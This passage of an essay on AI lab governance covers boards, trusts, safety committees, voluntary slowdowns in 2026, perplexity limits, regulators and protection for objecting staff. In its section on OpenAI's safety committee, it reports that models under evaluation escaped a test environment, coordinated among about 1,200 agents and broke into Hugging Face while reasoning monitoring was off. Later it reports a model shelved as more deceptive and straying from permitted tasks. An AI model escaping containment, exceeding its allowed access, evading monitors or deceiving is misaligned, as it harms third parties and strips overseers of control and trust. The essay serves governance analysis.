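| Protecting objectors | Tenure protects professors, though not students or staff on short contracts | Managers can dismiss critics, who may also lose shares |

American universities have committees that must approve experiments on people or dangerous microbes, but training an AI model rarely needs their approval. This hardly matters while universities cannot afford to train the largest models, but it would if governments gave them the computers to do so.

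Universities also protect critics better against companies than against governments. Tenure keeps a professor in a job, but a government that pays for more than half of university research can punish the whole institution. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, urges universities to shield researchers from both companies and governments, but notes that American universities have recently lost large amounts of federal funding and been threatened with investigation.

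### Where the earlier cases stop being a guide

The earlier cases seldom involved a risk of irreversible harm. When AT&T broke up its neural-network team, others could take up the work later, but a serious accident with a very capable AI system might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

This changes the value of having many independent decision-makers. Having many investors helps an unorthodox idea, because only one of them has to back it. But suppose five companies could build a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is 41%, and with twenty companies it is 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Real companies share evidence and staff, so their mistakes are not independent, but more developers still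 mean more chances for one to get it wrong.

The closest precedent comes from biology. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists largely complied. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the NIH wrote the safety rules that later slowed the university teams working on insulin.

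That pause had several advantages that a pause in AI would lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly any made money from the work, and most American ones depended on NIH funding. The rules did not bind companies that took no federal money. The episode shows that scientists can agree to wait, but because the feared accidents never happened, it does not show that their rules would have contained a real danger.

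### OpenAI's move away from a pure non-profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The first outside investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors.

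In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not use it without losing the staff. Many employees expected to sell shares soon, which gave them a financial reason to want the company to carry on as before.

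Investors later pressed for a more conventional company structure. The profit cap seemed to make them nervous, and part of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese firm SoftBank in April 2025 depended on OpenAI restructuring, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. OpenAI had planned for the non-profit to give up control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities.

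In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The change removed the profit cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's chair points out that the Foundation will have more to spend on good causes if the company succeeds. The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to favour fast growth at the company it supervises.

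Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that the board is not alone in having that power. On safety and security, the memorandum allows the directors to consider only the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. It also allows a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board to halt a model's release even when the company's own risk limits would permit it.

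These powers would matter more if the Foundation and the company had different directors. When the restructuring took effect, their boards were almost identical, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out. Only the safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Christiano will also sit on the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

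OpenAI must also publish the charter it wrote as a non-profit, in which it promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that came close to AGI first. No rival has yet tested this promise, and keeping it would be very expensive for a company with so many shareholders.

### What OpenAI's safety committee has done

Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. Its requests for more information had also held up other models, and he said that nobody had resisted. The committee has therefore used its power, but OpenAI has not explained which models were delayed, for how long or why.

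A much harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026) collected the details. About 1,200 AI agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity with the evaluation on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on those evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

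The coalition opposed the restructuring, so it has reason to look for faults, but many of these facts come from OpenAI itself. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

The committee's power to block a release did not help here, because the models had not been released. The committee also has authority over development, so it could perhaps have ordered the tests to stop, but only if someone had told it about them in time.

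OpenAI's written safety policies have a similar gap, because the broader one has no clear legal penalty behind it. This is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which covers models that only OpenAI's own staff use. In it, OpenAI promises to stop further development when a model reaches certain critical abilities. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second document, but it mostly covers models that outsiders can use.

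### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. Unusually, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees whose terms are meant to prevent them from having a financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that they can remove directors they elect.

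The trustees have used their power to appoint directors. For example, Anthropic announced that they had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. They have not publicly removed anyone or opposed the company's management. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation's board | The Trust, for a share that rises to a majority under the 2023 terms, and other shareholders |
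| Who can remove them | The Foundation's board, though not it alone | The Trust, for those it elects |
| Who can block a release | Management, the company's board and the Foundation's safety committee | Management and the board, with the trustees acting through directors they elect |
| Tests so far | The board dismissed Altman in 2023 and staff forced a reversal; the safety committee formally requested two delays | The Trust has appointed directors but has had no public conflict with management |

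OpenAI has a stronger formal check on individual releases, while Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separated from the company's finances. Neither arrangement has yet stopped management from doing something it badly wanted to do.

Fan and Nguyen propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that every AI start-up should have a board committee for safety and security. That would at least make somebody responsible. OpenAI's experience suggests such a committee would also need its own staff and a right to hear about incidents quickly.

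### Delays at both companies in 2026

Both companies slowed down several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

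Holding back that model was sensible, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice much for safety. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, and the replacement was ready within weeks.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by sales. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, which a thief could use to run the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from improving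 and running models to safety-related work.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic is now publicly traded, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, according to a newsletter that cites Reuters (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted very differently to a six-month delay.

### Why six weeks may gain only a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, though its forecasters suspect this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

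The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the wait. Suppose better methods cut the computation a model needs by about 4% a week, and the original training run would have taken fifteen weeks. After a six-week wait, the run would take about twelve weeks. The model would be finished about three weeks late instead of six, and rivals would not be delayed.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast, because six weeks can erase much of one company's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a given level. Anthropic also wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and the forecast does not measure how much that work will achieve.

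Amodei proposed a separate limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

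Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Their result is not independent confirmation, because it depends on the same model of AI progress, and nobody has yet observed the kind of progress it describes.

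These figures still fall well short of what Amodei hopes for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that began the series, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that only six more generations of models separate today's systems from very dangerous ones. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate, and Amodei himself calls it a small first step.

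### A limit based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits on their models, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A company would not exceed a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose it gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, and the correct one after that 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For *n* tokens, the calculation uses the *n*th root. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A lower number means a better model for both.

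A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is very useful for research and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for success. Two models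 with a perplexity of 4 could therefore differ enormously in what they can do.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company near the limit could, for example, leave some kinds of text out of pretraining to keep its model's perplexity high, then teach the missing skills later. A workable limit would have to combine perplexity with tests of the finished model.

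The exchange has revealed figures that both companies normally keep secret, but it has not yet produced a limit that either must obey.

### Whether companies can restrain themselves

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published when the list was shorter, reports that the signatories included senior executives.

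Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 8 if both go slowly and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. Racing is worth 2 more to each company whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 4 instead of 8. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make both go slowly. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

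Amodei thinks competition can also improve behaviour. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. He calls this a race to the top. He admits that the approach has a weakness, because it works best for the leading company and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, so the benefit of raising other companies to them does not justify racing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

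The race to the top probably works for practices that help a company recruit more than they set it back, such as publishing safety research. A long delay could lose a company its lead, and no number of recruits would make up for that. This fits the record of 2026, when companies held back for weeks on their own but none did so for months.

Many people in the industry agree that it needs common rules. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes remarks in which Pachocki expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies had agreed on shared standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Companies may not be able to arrange a slowdown by themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says that, for this reason, some useful kinds of coordination would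 need government support.

People who want rules disagree about how long a slowdown must last. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think that safety will take many years of slower work. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Rules in democratic countries might provide a slowdown of a year or two, but almost certainly not one of ten years.

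### Government oversight so far

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Neither company's overseers have forced such a withdrawal. Companies officially volunteer for a scheme that gives the government early access to new models, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore stop a release quickly, but it has not published criteria, so companies cannot know in advance what would satisfy it.

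Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by December 4. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European law does not regulate testing before release, just as a rule that applies only to releases would not.

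### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic immediately committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators. Lifland, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, supports making this arrangement compulsory.

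This would provide some of the outside checking that universities get from publication, without making the methods public. It could also have helped in June, when OpenAI's own staff decided to let the suspicious evaluation continue.

The strongest objection to giving evaluators deep access is the security risk. Every additional person with that access is another possible route for spies or thieves, and a few evaluators who visit several companies might know more secrets than any employee. Companies could reduce this risk by having evaluators work only on company premises and machines.

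Banking, which Amodei cites as a precedent, also shows that evaluators need more than access. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators need to report to someone who can order the company to stop, and they need a legal right to remain in place when their findings are unwelcome. Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress before publication, which shows the limits of access on a company's terms.

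### Public computers for universities

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024), co-written by ImageNet creator Fei-Fei Li, argues for more public investment in university AI. It points out that Google's first transformer cost less than $1,000 to train in 2017, whereas Gemini Ultra cost almost $200 million in 2023.

Public computing would mainly help steer the direction of research. University scientists could use it to test methods that companies neglect and to check companies' claims about models whose weights are public. Schneier and Sanders recommend following the example of Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its makers released the weights, the data and the development process. They aimed to build a trustworthy model for industry and public administration, and did not try to match the frontier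 labs.

The obvious objection to public computers for university research is their cost. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced it would buy 300 of the best AI chips and Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Governments could spend a great deal and still leave universities unable to study effects that appear only in the largest models. For many safety questions, access to the companies' own models would be cheaper and more informative than a smaller public copy. Public computers make most sense for early tests of alternatives, which need far less computing power than a frontier training run.

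If governments paid for frontier-scale computers, they would create another developer of potentially dangerous systems, in institutions with little power to stop a project. Before buying the computers, they would need to decide who could halt a training run.

### A shared laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve member states. Its members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. In a 2017 New York Times article, the American psychologist Gary Marcus called for a similar international effort in AI.

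Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing that a single international body develop the most advanced AI while its member states ban everyone else from doing so. In the earlier example, this would reduce the chance of any laboratory misjudging the dangerous system from 41% with five laboratories to 10% with one. Without the ban, the shared laboratory would be a sixth competitor.

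The ban also creates the greatest danger, because whoever controlled the only advanced AI could become extremely powerful, with no rival system to check them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson gave this as their main reason for opposing a single merged project. Altman and Brockman also see competition as a protection against concentrated power, though they run one of the competing companies.

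CERN is a poor model in other ways. It can publish everything because nobody can use its discoveries as a weapon, while an AGI laboratory would have to keep its most important work secret from outsiders and perhaps from some of its own members. CERN's largest accelerator first ran in 2008, 14 years after it was approved, whereas frontier labs replace their models several times a year. CERN's annual budget, a little over a billion Swiss francs, is less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend each year.

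A joint laboratory for safety research would avoid the problem of concentrated power and cost much less. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) considers one, but warns that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them, and that companies might not give it enough access. The laboratory would need the same legal rights as the embedded evaluators.

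### Protection for staff who object

Employees often know about a danger before directors or evaluators do. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI could take back shares from departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. The company dropped the practice. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to punish people who raised concerns about risk and to give them an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. California has since passed a law that protects some employees of frontier labs who report serious risks.

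Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was safer than most dissent, because hundreds of colleagues and some executives signed too. An employee who tries to stop a particular project takes a much greater risk. If that employee holds $3 million in shares that the company could still withhold, and sees a 20% chance of losing them by objecting, the expected loss is $600,000, even if the law would eventually provide some compensation.

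Tenure would remove most of the personal risk of objecting, but a company can't safely promise a safety researcher a permanent post with permanent access to its models. A researcher who objects might be wrong, careless with secrets or working for a rival. University tenure also takes years to earn, which is too long in a field that changes every few months.

Companies could protect safety researchers' income instead of their jobs. A dismissed researcher might keep two years' salary and most of the promised shares unless an independent panel found misconduct. Managers could still remove someone they distrusted, but they would have to pay for it. If the researcher in the example could lose only $1 million, the average cost of objecting would fall to $200,000. Manso's advice on dismissal payments for managers rests on the same idea.

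Such protection works only if the objection reaches someone who can act on it. At OpenAI, the natural recipient is the Foundation's safety committee, because its members are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests in their decisions. The committee would need its own technical staff to judge quickly whether an employee who wanted to stop a test was right.
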